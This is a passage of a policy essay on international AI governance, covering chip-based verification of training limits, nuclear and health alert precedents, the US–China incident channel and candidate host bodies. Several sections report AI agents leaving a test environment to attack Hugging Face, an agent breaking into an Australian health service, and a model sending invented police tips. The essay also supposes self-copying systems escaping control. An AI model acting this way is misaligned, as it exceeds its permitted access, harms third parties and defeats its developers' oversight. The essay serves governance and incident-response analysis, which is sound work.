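These prospects assume that the owner is not trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace many of the rest, which would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

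An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. By this rough estimate, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month, and 1,000 chips would take about ten months. Satellites would therefore probably catch a fast violation of a limit at that level. But Scher and colleagues set their prohibition at 10^24 operations, which 1,000 chips could reach in about a month in an ordinary-looking building. Four of the eight proposals set a strict limit on training, and the limits vary by a factor of a thousand.

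Inspectors, cameras and satellites exist, but they are not yet a complete system that inspectors could use. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the overall schemes for tracking and monitoring chips as "not yet finalized", with costs and details still to settle. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips, the legal obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

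Chip checks would also suit a limit on the size of training runs better than a rule requiring tests before release. Under a testing rule, they could reveal that a developer had trained a large model without declaring it, but inspectors would still have to test the model to learn whether it was dangerous.

### Is there a gap without a rule?

Monitoring compliance is "not performed" because no international body has a mandate to check whether states or developers keep an agreement on frontier AI. A skeptic can object that this is not a gap, since no binding global rule on frontier AI exists and an inspectorate founded today would have nothing to inspect. On this view, governments should decide what to prohibit before they set up inspections, as they did with chemical weapons.

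An inspectorate created before there are rules to check would use up money and scarce experts with no work to do. Governments sometimes accept rules they cannot check. More than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975 and has no inspectors. But the Soviet Union, which helped to write the convention, went on to run a huge secret weapons program in violation of it. The better argument for putting verification first is that governments will sign a rule they cannot check, but will not give up anything important because of it.

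The history of nuclear testing supports this version. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all tests, but could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but allowed them underground.

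In 1976 an international group of scientists began designing a seismic monitoring system to cover the part that diplomats had left out, twenty years before governments adopted a treaty banning every nuclear test. That treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring stations have detected all six of North Korea's tests. So governments can build and use a means of verification before a rule binds anyone, and doing so makes a later rule easier to accept.

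AI has no equivalent of that group, in which experts from rival states develop a method together under a government mandate. Ho and colleagues thought that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, but that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. Rival states could test that idea cheaply by having their experts rerun a small training run together, or by inviting each other to measure a data center that holds no secrets. Even if a trial failed, negotiators would learn which rules to avoid.

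Waiting for the rule is a bigger problem for AI than it was for the nuclear scientists. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1976, but the computing power needed for a model of a given ability keeps falling, so with each year of delay inspectors will have to find smaller buildings.

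## Who coordinates in an AI emergency

Emergency coordination is easier to start than verification in that governments do not first have to agree on what to prohibit. A state that has signed no AI rules still needs to know, preferably within hours, if a foreign company has lost control of an AI system that is breaking into computers.

Handling an AI emergency takes six steps. Governments define which events count as incidents, and someone has to detect them. The government that learns of an incident notifies others. Together they assess its severity, coordinate their response, and afterwards work out how to prevent another. A failure at an early step usually undermines the later ones, since experts cannot assess an incident that nobody has reported.

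### How nuclear and health alerts work

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Other governments found out two days later, after a radiation alarm went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometers away. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and the Soviet news agency published a short announcement that evening. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force that October. More than 120 states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia.

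The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could affect safety in another state. The government responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected of the accident's time, place and nature. It must then keep sending the information others need to protect themselves, such as the probable cause, the size of the release and the weather. Each party names a contact point staffed at all hours, and the IAEA has one too.

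The convention was weaker on what happens after a country reports an accident. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometers of the plant, while the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometers away. That September, the IAEA's members asked its staff to analyze accidents as they happen and forecast how they might develop, in addition to passing on messages.

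Health alerts follow a more detailed procedure. Under the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, a government that learns of an unusual outbreak asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

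If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and when it asks a government about one, the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. The WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee of outside experts, decides whether to declare an international emergency and can do so even if the affected country disagrees. The Director-General then issues non-binding recommendations.

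COVID-19 tested most of these steps. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and got an answer on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. On 22 and 23 January the expert committee split over whether the outbreak was an emergency, and the Director-General declared one on 30 January. Many governments then restricted travel from China against the WHO's advice.

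Reporting quickly can also harm the country that does it. When South African scientists identified the Omicron variant in November 2021 and reported it, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. Similarly, if a government reports an AI accident, foreign customers could leave its companies and rivals could study the weakness it described.

The table compares the two systems with what exists for AI.

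| Step | Nuclear accidents | Health emergencies | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | A release that may affect safety across a border | Two of four questions, plus listed diseases | OECD definitions, with no agreed trigger for an alert |
| Detect | Plant operators and radiation monitors | National health services; the WHO also searches the news | Developers, victims and journalists |
| Notify | At once, to affected states and the IAEA | Within 24 hours, to the WHO | Duties to some national and EU authorities; a US–China channel agreed |
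| Assess | National experts and IAEA staff | The Director-General and an expert committee | No joint procedure |
| Align | The IAEA helps arrange assistance | Recommendations that are not binding | No joint procedure |
| Learn | Reviews and revised safety standards | Reviews and amended regulations | OECD records and UN panel briefs |

### Who records AI incidents, and who must report them

The OECD has done more international work on AI incidents than any other body. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the OECD calls it a hazard. The distinction matters in an emergency because a warning is most useful while an event is still a hazard.

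The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which opened in 2023, is a public database of incidents going back to 2014. Software searches news articles for AI incidents, groups articles about the same event and sorts the results by type of harm. This is an inexpensive way to see trends, but the database contains only what journalists have found, so it misses accidents that developers keep quiet.

In February 2025 the OECD introduced a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of which every report must cover. Regulators in Brazil and Korea, for example, could use it to file comparable reports. But countries don't have to use the framework, and it sets no reporting deadline and assigns nobody to receive reports around the clock.

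Companies have the legal duties to report incidents, and they report to their own regulators. In the European Union, developers of the largest general-purpose models must tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code for those models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines. A signatory's first report is due within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk uses of AI does not yet apply.

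California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to tell an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, so a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, although some cases in which a model deceives its own developer also count. China's rules cover cybersecurity in general, and since November 2025 they have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident.

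These laws would let several governments learn of an accident quickly, which none of them could count on three years ago. But none of the laws requires the authority that receives a report to warn governments outside its jurisdiction or, in the EU's case, outside the Union. California's emergency office could learn of an escaped AI system days before Indonesia's government, which might have only news reports to rely on.

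Computer emergency response teams, which handle computer break-ins for governments and companies, already share warnings and technical signs of an attack across borders. Hundreds of these teams, in more than a hundred countries, do so through FIRST, an association founded in 1990. Their cooperation depends on trust, and politics can interrupt it, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. Since 2024 the UN has also kept a directory of officials whom governments can call about a serious cyber incident, but the listed officials are not required to initiate contact themselves.

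### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The first AI-specific alert arrangement between rivals was proposed only a few weeks ago. Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026) reports that, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, US officials proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations took place in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

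According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released on 25 September, the United States and China "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text of 26 September has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The countries also agreed to continue the dialogue in November and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

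The difference in names is probably harmless, since the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The lack of a definition of "incident" is a bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to count as one, or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said the channel was for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later the public still did not know what would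 trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what either government should do after receiving a message, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. That danger is the best reason for having the channel. If a test goes wrong and an AI agent breaks into a foreign ministry's network, the people defending it may take this for espionage, and the government of the country the agent came from has only a few hours to convince them otherwise.

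The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They needed only one sentence to define a usable trigger for notification. The governments may have privately agreed on a trigger for AI, and they would have good reasons to keep some details secret. But the developers who would notice an incident first need to know what to report, so the trigger itself cannot stay secret for long.

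Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their agreements on AI were mostly about military use. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but it lists none, and the other two accounts do not support the claim.

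The leaders' talks took place, but it is less certain that the separate AI dialogue promised for November did, or that the Shenzhen meeting replaced it. None of the three accounts includes a start date or a trigger for the channel. The leaders will have another opportunity when they next meet, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The arrangement is fragile. The new AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, with the Treasury and China's commerce ministry in charge, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it. A line between rivals also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Mutual suspicion remains. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne.

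### Who knew, and when

The incidents of summer 2026 happened before the channel existed, so they show how alerts worked without one.

| Incident | When it happened | A public account | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent entered a government health statistics service in Australia | June | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | About three months |
| OpenAI agents left their test environment and reached Hugging Face | July | The UN panel's brief, 21 September | About two months |
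| A Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic's report, 9 October | Two to three months |

The Hugging Face case involves the most parties. OpenAI ran the test, so it had the records of what its agents had done. Hugging Face was the victim, and Clément Delangue's account of the company's defence suggests that Hugging Face noticed the attack while it was under way or soon afterwards. The Center on International Cooperation's account does not make clear whether OpenAI warned Hugging Face or Hugging Face complained to OpenAI, or when either told the US government. When the Security Council met, most of its members had no better official source than the UN panel's brief.

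No international body had a duty to act at any point. The UN panel chose the subject for its brief, and France chose to call the Council meeting. The OECD could record the incident once the press had covered it. The evaluation network's members could have discussed it, but didn't have to. OpenAI may have had to report to the EU's AI Office within five days if the code's deadline applied, but it is uncertain whether the law covers models that a company is still testing internally. OpenAI would have had to report to California's emergency office only if somebody had been hurt, or if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

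The Australian case is closer to Chernobyl, though far less serious, because an accident in one country's industry reached another country's territory. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, OpenAI's model entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records. The United States and Australia are close allies with strong informal contacts, and both belong to the evaluation network. Yet the US government had no duty to tell Australia about the intrusion, and might not have known about it. It is not clear when OpenAI found the intrusion or told the Australian government.

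The false police tip never crossed a border, but it shows how late detection can delay a report. In July, during Anthropic's own testing and internal use of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in October. A line between governments would not have shortened that delay, because at first nobody knew there was anything to report. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which may prevent a repeat but does not speed up detection.

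Under the WHO's four questions, the United States would have had to report the Australian intrusion, because it was unusual and crossed a border, and two yes answers are enough. The escape to Hugging Face was at least as unusual, and agents that can reach one online platform could reach others abroad, so it would probably have qualified too. The false tip was unusual but neither serious nor likely to spread, so it would not have qualified. These results are sensible for a test written for diseases, but a version for AI would need one more question, about whether another state might mistake the event for a deliberate attack.

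A first notice, adapted from the nuclear convention, could be short. It would give the time of the incident, the developer, whether the system was still running, which countries' computers it had reached, and how others could recognize it. The method of the break-in could follow once the vulnerability was fixed, which would ease governments' reluctance to share working methods of attack.

### Are the cyber and health systems enough?

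Some incidents would not need an AI alert system. If criminals use AI to attack hospitals, cyber response teams will treat it as a cyberattack. If someone uses a model to help create a pathogen, doctors will see the patients and the WHO's rules will apply, since they cover disease of any origin. An AI fault that damaged a reactor and threatened a release across a border would trigger the nuclear convention. One view is that governments should respond to the harm first, using people who have practiced for years, and deal with the cause later. A separate AI alert system might even slow the response if officials argued over whether an event was an AI incident or a cyber incident.

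This argument is good and probably covers most AI incidents so far. All three summer cases involved computers that their owners could defend in ordinary ways. A cyber team in Australia did not need to know much about language models to close off a statistics service.

The existing systems are much weaker before anyone has been harmed. Suppose a developer releases a model that anyone can download, then discovers a month later that it reliably helps people make a dangerous virus. Health ministries would have no outbreak to assess, and cyber teams would have no break-in to trace. The OECD would call this a hazard, and the developer might tell its own government. Other governments would want to know the same day, because they could tighten controls on laboratory supplies or watch for particular orders.

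A model that fails in many countries at once is also hard to handle. Banks in Brazil, Turkey and Vietnam could each see their AI agents behave strangely after the same update. Each national team would look for a local fault, and only the developer could readily see that the cause was shared. Cyber teams exchange technical signs of attacks and would eventually notice a pattern, but they would find out days sooner if the developer's home government had a duty to pass on what it knew. The WHO handles a similar problem with outbreaks by having every country report to one place.

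An AI system that copies itself onto computers in several countries would be the hardest emergency to handle with existing tools. Cyber teams could remove the copies they found but could not tell whether they had found them all, and one country could undo another's work by leaving copies running. Governments would need to agree on the order in which to act, whether to disconnect services that people depend on, and who speaks to the developer. Ministers, not response teams, have the authority to decide the last two.

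These cases are less common than cyberattacks, and the last one has not happened on a large scale, but they are the cases where a few hours matter most. Governments would not need to replace the cyber and health systems to handle them, because a warning about a model could go to the same response teams and health ministries if someone had a duty to send it. Speakers at the Security Council in September asked for roughly this when they called for shared incident reporting. Who could run it depends on the charters of the existing bodies.

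### The grade

No body passes all five tests for emergency coordination.

The OECD has its members' support for defining and recording incidents, but it has no mandate to raise an alarm. China is not a member, and the OECD's incident monitor draws only on news reports. The EU's AI Office has the best access in principle to information about incidents because developers must report to it, but neither the United States nor China takes part, and the Office has no duty to warn them. The WHO and the IAEA run working alert systems with round-the-clock staff, but an AI incident reaches them only if it makes people ill or releases radiation. The United States also left the WHO in January 2026.

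The US–China channel does best on coverage. Its mandate is a single sentence. The US government can use it only for incidents it knows about, and American developers have no general federal duty to report incidents. Outsiders can't judge the channel's capacity without knowing who staffs it, and neither government has announced using the channel.

Emergency coordination therefore gets the grade "not performed". Governments have begun to define and record AI incidents, but no international body has both a mandate to alert other states and a working way to do it. If the United States and China published a trigger for warnings and began sending them to each other, the notification step would merit "partly performed", although about 190 other states would still depend on what those two governments chose to share.

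## Whether an existing body could take on the missing functions

A body that passes on warnings needs much less from governments than one that inspects developers. For an alert system, governments have to name officials who can be reached at any hour, agree on what triggers a message, and be willing to send the first one. An inspectorate also needs governments' consent by treaty, expert staff, and a secure way to handle secrets. An existing organization that would do inspections poorly could still run an alert system well.

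Six existing bodies are plausible hosts for one task or the other.

| Body | What it may do now | How its members could widen that | US and China | Keeping secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Economic cooperation, including decisions that bind its members | Agreement of all members, though a member may abstain | US only | Rules for confidential government data, but no secure site for testing models |
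| ITU | Telecommunications, and AI related to them | A conference every four years; amending its constitution takes two-thirds of the delegations | Both | No system for holding models or their weaknesses |
| ISO and IEC | Voluntary standards | Votes of national standards bodies | Both, through those bodies | Little need so far |
| Evaluation network | Joint work on testing methods | Agreement of its ten members | US only | Each national institute keeps its own |
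| UN Secretariat office | Tasks that the General Assembly or Security Council assigns | A resolution | Both | A poor record |
| IAEA | Nuclear energy and nuclear safeguards | Two-thirds of its conference, then ratification by two-thirds of all members | Both | Decades of practice with industrial secrets |

### What the ITU decided in Doha

The ITU's members just had a chance to widen its mandate at the Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest authority, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

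The conference started from ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022), which allows the agency to work on AI related to telecommunications, "within its mandate and core competencies". This work is mostly using AI to run networks more efficiently and building networks that can carry AI services. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups the agency's AI activities under solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy.

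Governments sent six proposals for changing the resolution. According to Anthony Rutkowski's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* on CircleID, the American one would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. Rutkowski considered the other five modest. They came from African, European and Arab groups, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam.

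*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the ITU conference agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills. *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) describes this as an expansion of the agency's AI work. But the listed priorities do not include checking developers or handling AI emergencies. The public cannot tell whether the provisional Final Acts include any of the American prohibition, because the ITU restricts them to authorized users. The next ordinary conference is due in 2030, though two-thirds of the members could ask for an extraordinary one sooner.

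Delegates also agreed to support disaster warning systems for all hazards, the closest they came to emergency coordination. The ITU already recommends a standard format for public warnings, the Common Alerting Protocol. Governments could use that format for AI warnings without changing anyone's mandate, so the ITU could help deliver warnings even if it never decides when to issue them.

The ITU counts both the United States and China as members, but membership doesn't guarantee that they trust it. Both countries won seats on its Council and its Radio Regulations Board, and its American Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ran unopposed for re-election (Alexander 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on security standards, said of the Chinese participants that "they have planned it, they have organized themselves" (Tech Policy Press, *Can the United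 Nations Bring the World Together on AI*). A Chinese state-backed academy leads the ITU's push on evaluating AI. The American government wanted the ITU out of AI governance altogether, so it is unlikely to let the ITU evaluate American models.

### The nuclear agency's charter

The IAEA has experience that the ITU lacks in inspecting facilities, guarding industrial secrets and answering emergency calls, and both the United States and China are members. But its statute concerns atomic energy. Article III lets the agency apply safeguards when the parties to an agreement request them, but only if the activities are nuclear.

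Governments would therefore have to amend the IAEA's statute before the agency could inspect AI developers. Under Article XVIII, two-thirds of the members voting at the General Conference must approve an amendment, and then two-thirds of all members must accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Three amendments have passed both stages, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and all changed the rules for the Board of Governors. In 1999 members approved a plan to enlarge the Board, but too few have accepted it for it to take effect. An amendment on AI would be far more contentious than these.

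An amendment to the IAEA's statute binds every member once it takes effect, including those that voted against it, but a member that will not accept the amendment may withdraw. A member that the nuclear system needs could therefore leave over a dispute about AI. This is a strong reason not to amend the statute, whether or not AI models resemble nuclear material.

Governments could still use the IAEA's methods for AI. *International AI Institutions* cites an argument by Stewart that nuclear safeguards do not suit AI systems, and that the IAEA's advisory missions are a better example. On these missions, outside specialists review a country's nuclear preparations at its invitation. A similar team could review how well a developer protects its model weights. Governments could set one up without amending the IAEA's statute, and former IAEA staff could train it. The UN Chief Executives Board for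 Coordination also favored borrowing audit procedures from the nuclear, aviation and shipping agencies, but warned that AI is much more decentralized than those industries.

### What the other four could do

The OECD's 1960 convention allows its members to take binding decisions, so they could legally adopt a rule on AI inspections. Any member can block a decision by voting against it, but a member that abstains neither blocks the decision nor is bound by it. The United States could block such a rule, or abstain and leave its developers outside it.

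China is not a member of the OECD, but this is less of an obstacle because the OECD opens some of its work to non-members. Brazil and South Africa have joined its convention against bribing foreign officials, whose parties send examiners to one another's countries. China takes part in a forum on tax transparency that the OECD hosts. An OECD register of AI incidents could also be open to non-members, and it could use the definitions and reporting criteria the OECD already has. China might join a register much sooner than it would accept OECD inspectors.

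Both countries belong to ISO and IEC, but through standards bodies. The American member, ANSI, is a private nonprofit and cannot consent to anything on the US government's behalf. One proposal cited in *International AI Institutions* would put an AI ethics and safety unit inside the IEC, modeled partly on the UN food agency's early warning system for food safety. The unit could standardize warnings and audit methods, but somebody with authority would still have to send the warnings and admit the auditors.

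The evaluation network has the right specialists but almost no formal structure. It has a mission statement instead of a charter, and Britain coordinates it. Its members could agree on new duties at their next meeting without ratification, but any member could drop them just as easily.

An office in the UN Secretariat has more legal freedom to act than any of these bodies. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any matter that may threaten peace to the Security Council, without asking a government first. The General Assembly can also give the Secretariat investigative work by resolution. In 1987 it asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports that a state has used chemical or biological weapons, and the Security Council endorsed the arrangement the next year. The Secretariat keeps a list of experts and laboratories that member states nominate for these investigations.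 In August 2013 a UN team was already in Damascus when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta. The Syrian government let the team visit, and within a month the team confirmed that the nerve agent sarin had been used.

The same arrangement would suit some AI incidents. After an OpenAI agent entered Australia's health statistics service, Australia could have invited testers from several institutes to examine the computers and publish a joint finding. But OpenAI held the agent's records, and the team could not have seen them unless OpenAI or the US government agreed, whereas in Syria the decisive evidence was on the territory of the state that had to consent.

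The UN, a possible host for an alert system, has itself become a victim. Its trade and development body, UNCTAD, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI told it about activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times, according to Arete News. The case gives the UN a good reason to want an alert system but does little to show that it can keep secrets safe. In 2019, hackers also broke into dozens of servers at its offices in Geneva and Vienna. The Secretariat is about to change leaders, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, regard building on the UN's recent AI work as a key task for the next Secretary-General, who could instead let it lapse.

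### How long the precedents took

Governments have used each kind of arrangement before, and the dates are a useful check on claims about speed.

| Arrangement | Beginning | In operation | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | October 1986 | A treaty served by the IAEA |
| Financial Action Task Force | G7 summit, July 1989 | First recommendations, April 1990 | A G7 declaration |
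| UN directory of cyber contacts | Agreement on its design, July 2023 | May 2024 | A text adopted by consensus |
| Climate panel (IPCC) | Requests from UN governing bodies, 1987 | First meeting, November 1988 | Decisions of the UN's weather and environment agencies |
| IAEA | President Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | Its own treaty |
| Chemical weapons organization (OPCW) | Negotiating group, 1980 | April 1997 | The treaty it enforces |

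The three quickest took less than a year, and one of them, the task force, was a new body, so using an existing organization was evidently not what made the other two fast. Governments moved faster when they had to give up little than when they had to let foreign inspectors in. They also had a reason to hurry after Chernobyl.

Starting dates can also make organizations seem to have developed faster than they did. The IAEA's founders signed its statute in October 1956, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958), and the agency opened the next year. But it adopted its first safeguards rules only in 1961, and its main task came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, as *International AI Institutions* points out. The climate panel produced its first report within two years of first meeting, but it drew on almost two decades of international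 scientific assessments.

Of the six bodies, the OPCW took the longest to negotiate but the least time to start work. A preparatory commission hired and trained inspectors for four years while governments ratified the treaty, and inspections began within weeks of the treaty taking effect. All six cases are successes, however, and a fair average would also include failed proposals. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed an international authority that would own the world's most dangerous nuclear facilities, but governments never created it. Nobody knows how many such proposals have failed.

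### Four routes

Governments could widen an existing body's mandate. This is the cheapest route, and it would supply members, offices, translators and a payroll from the first day. The OECD could agree to receive incident reports around the clock, or the General Assembly could add AI to the duties of the officials listed in its cyber directory. This would not work for inspections, because a resolution does not bind OpenAI or DeepSeek, and none of the six bodies could test a frontier model at short notice without borrowing staff from the national institutes.

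Another possibility is to give the evaluation network a secretariat and duties. Its members could promise to report serious incidents to one another within a day of learning of them, to lend testers to members that ask, and to let a panel settle conflicting test results. The Financial Action Task Force is the obvious model, including for the secretariat's location, since its own is at the OECD in Paris. It began with sixteen members and now has about forty.

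The network would bring expertise that no other candidate has, but it could take a long time to admit a rival, as the task force did. China joined the task force in 2007, eighteen years after its founding. The United States describes its role in the evaluation network partly as countering authoritarian influence, so China may take longer to join than any other state. New duties might also drive out the United States, whose participation has so far required very little of it. The institutes, like the two governments on the US–China channel, could pass on only the incidents they knew about.

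Supporters of gradual change can point to trade. Governments began applying a tariff agreement in 1948 with only a small secretariat, and turned it into the World Trade Organization in 1995. This approach worked, but it took forty-seven years. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed a similar path for AI, according to *International AI Institutions*.

A treaty served by an existing body could provide the legal consent that the other two routes lack. The parties would write the rule, accept inspections and pay an organization to carry them out or keep the records. Not all of the organization's members would have to join, so the United States, China and the European Union could make a treaty and use an organization whose other members had no vote on it. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents worked this way and required no change to the IAEA's statute, because nuclear accidents already fell within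 the agency's field.

AI falls outside that field, which makes this route difficult. The IAEA has inspectors, but its charter does not cover AI. The ITU's charter covers AI only in telecommunications. The OECD's would cover more, but China is not a member. The UN Secretariat could take on the work but could not keep the secrets safe. A treaty could divide the job, with the UN receiving declarations and national institutes supplying inspectors. Each part would then depend on the others to pass information along, which is the weakness of the present arrangements. Ratification could also take years, especially in the United States, where a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

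A new organization would let governments design its voting rules, secure rooms and duty to act specifically for AI from the beginning. Chesterman's proposal for an international AI agency, reviewed in *International AI Institutions*, copies the IAEA's Board of Governors because a small board can supervise the work all year, while a general conference meets once a year. The agency would also collect information about AI systems that had escaped control and warn states early. A founding treaty would be just as hard to ratify, and the founders would also have to find a budget and a site. A new organization would not bring in a state that rejects inspections on principle, either.

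For verification, the treaty matters more than the body that carries it out, because any body would need mostly new inspectors, a new laboratory and new security rules. If the United States and China ever agree to inspections, they will probably choose the body that each distrusts least, which may be a joint commission of just the two countries.

### An alert desk without a treaty

Governments could build a basic emergency alert system from existing parts without waiting for that agreement. The UN's directory names officials to contact, and the OECD's reporting criteria are a starting point for an incident form. The evaluation network's institutes could help judge how serious an incident is. Messages from the US–China channel could go to all other governments unless they contained details that would help an attacker.

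Governments have not agreed on which incidents should trigger a report. The trigger would have to be narrow, because officials would soon ignore a desk that forwarded every chatbot error. A sensible first rule would cover any AI system that is operating outside its developer's control and has reached computers in another country. That rule would have covered OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian service but not the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

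Nobody could punish a government for keeping quiet about an accident, so a voluntary reporting desk would need permission to act on reports from victims, security companies and the press, as the World Health Organization does with outbreaks. It would also need a way to correct mistakes, since a false alarm could drive away a developer's customers. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Gutierrez that would let a central secretariat issue alerts like Interpol's notices about wanted people, and let developers contest them before an arbitration board.

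Such a desk would mostly help with notification. Ministers would still have to decide how to respond, but they would have several hours' more warning. The desk is worth having even if a verification system is never set up. Starting on a voluntary basis would not rule out a treaty later.

### What would change each side's mind

The case for extending existing bodies depends on the claim that they can take on new work sooner than a new organization could. The alert desk is a fair test of that claim because it would cost little and need no inspectors. If no body has the task by the time the General Assembly finishes its review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027, the claim will look weak. It would also look weaker if the ITU's published resolution turns out to contain the American prohibition, since that would show that one powerful member can keep a universal agency from taking on new work.

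If an existing body used borrowed staff to run a trial in which American and Chinese experts measured each other's data centers, and both governments accepted the results, the cost of founding a new organization would be hard to justify. Advocates of a new organization also need to show that governments would pay for it. The governments that backed September's call for control of frontier AI could fund a preparatory commission now, without the United States or China, and have it train inspectors as the chemical weapons commission did. If they will not fund that, they probably would not fund an inspectorate.

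The case for national and bilateral control depends partly on how the United States and China treat other countries. If the United States learned of an incident, warned China and left a third country to find out from the press, the argument that others benefit from a deal they did not sign would fail. If it warned the third country within a day, without any duty to do so, a global desk would seem less urgent. An unresolved accusation of cheating would also weaken the case for purely national checks, because neither government would believe the other's inspectors.

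The next serious incident will provide some of this evidence if someone records when the developer, its government, and the people whose computers it reached each found out.
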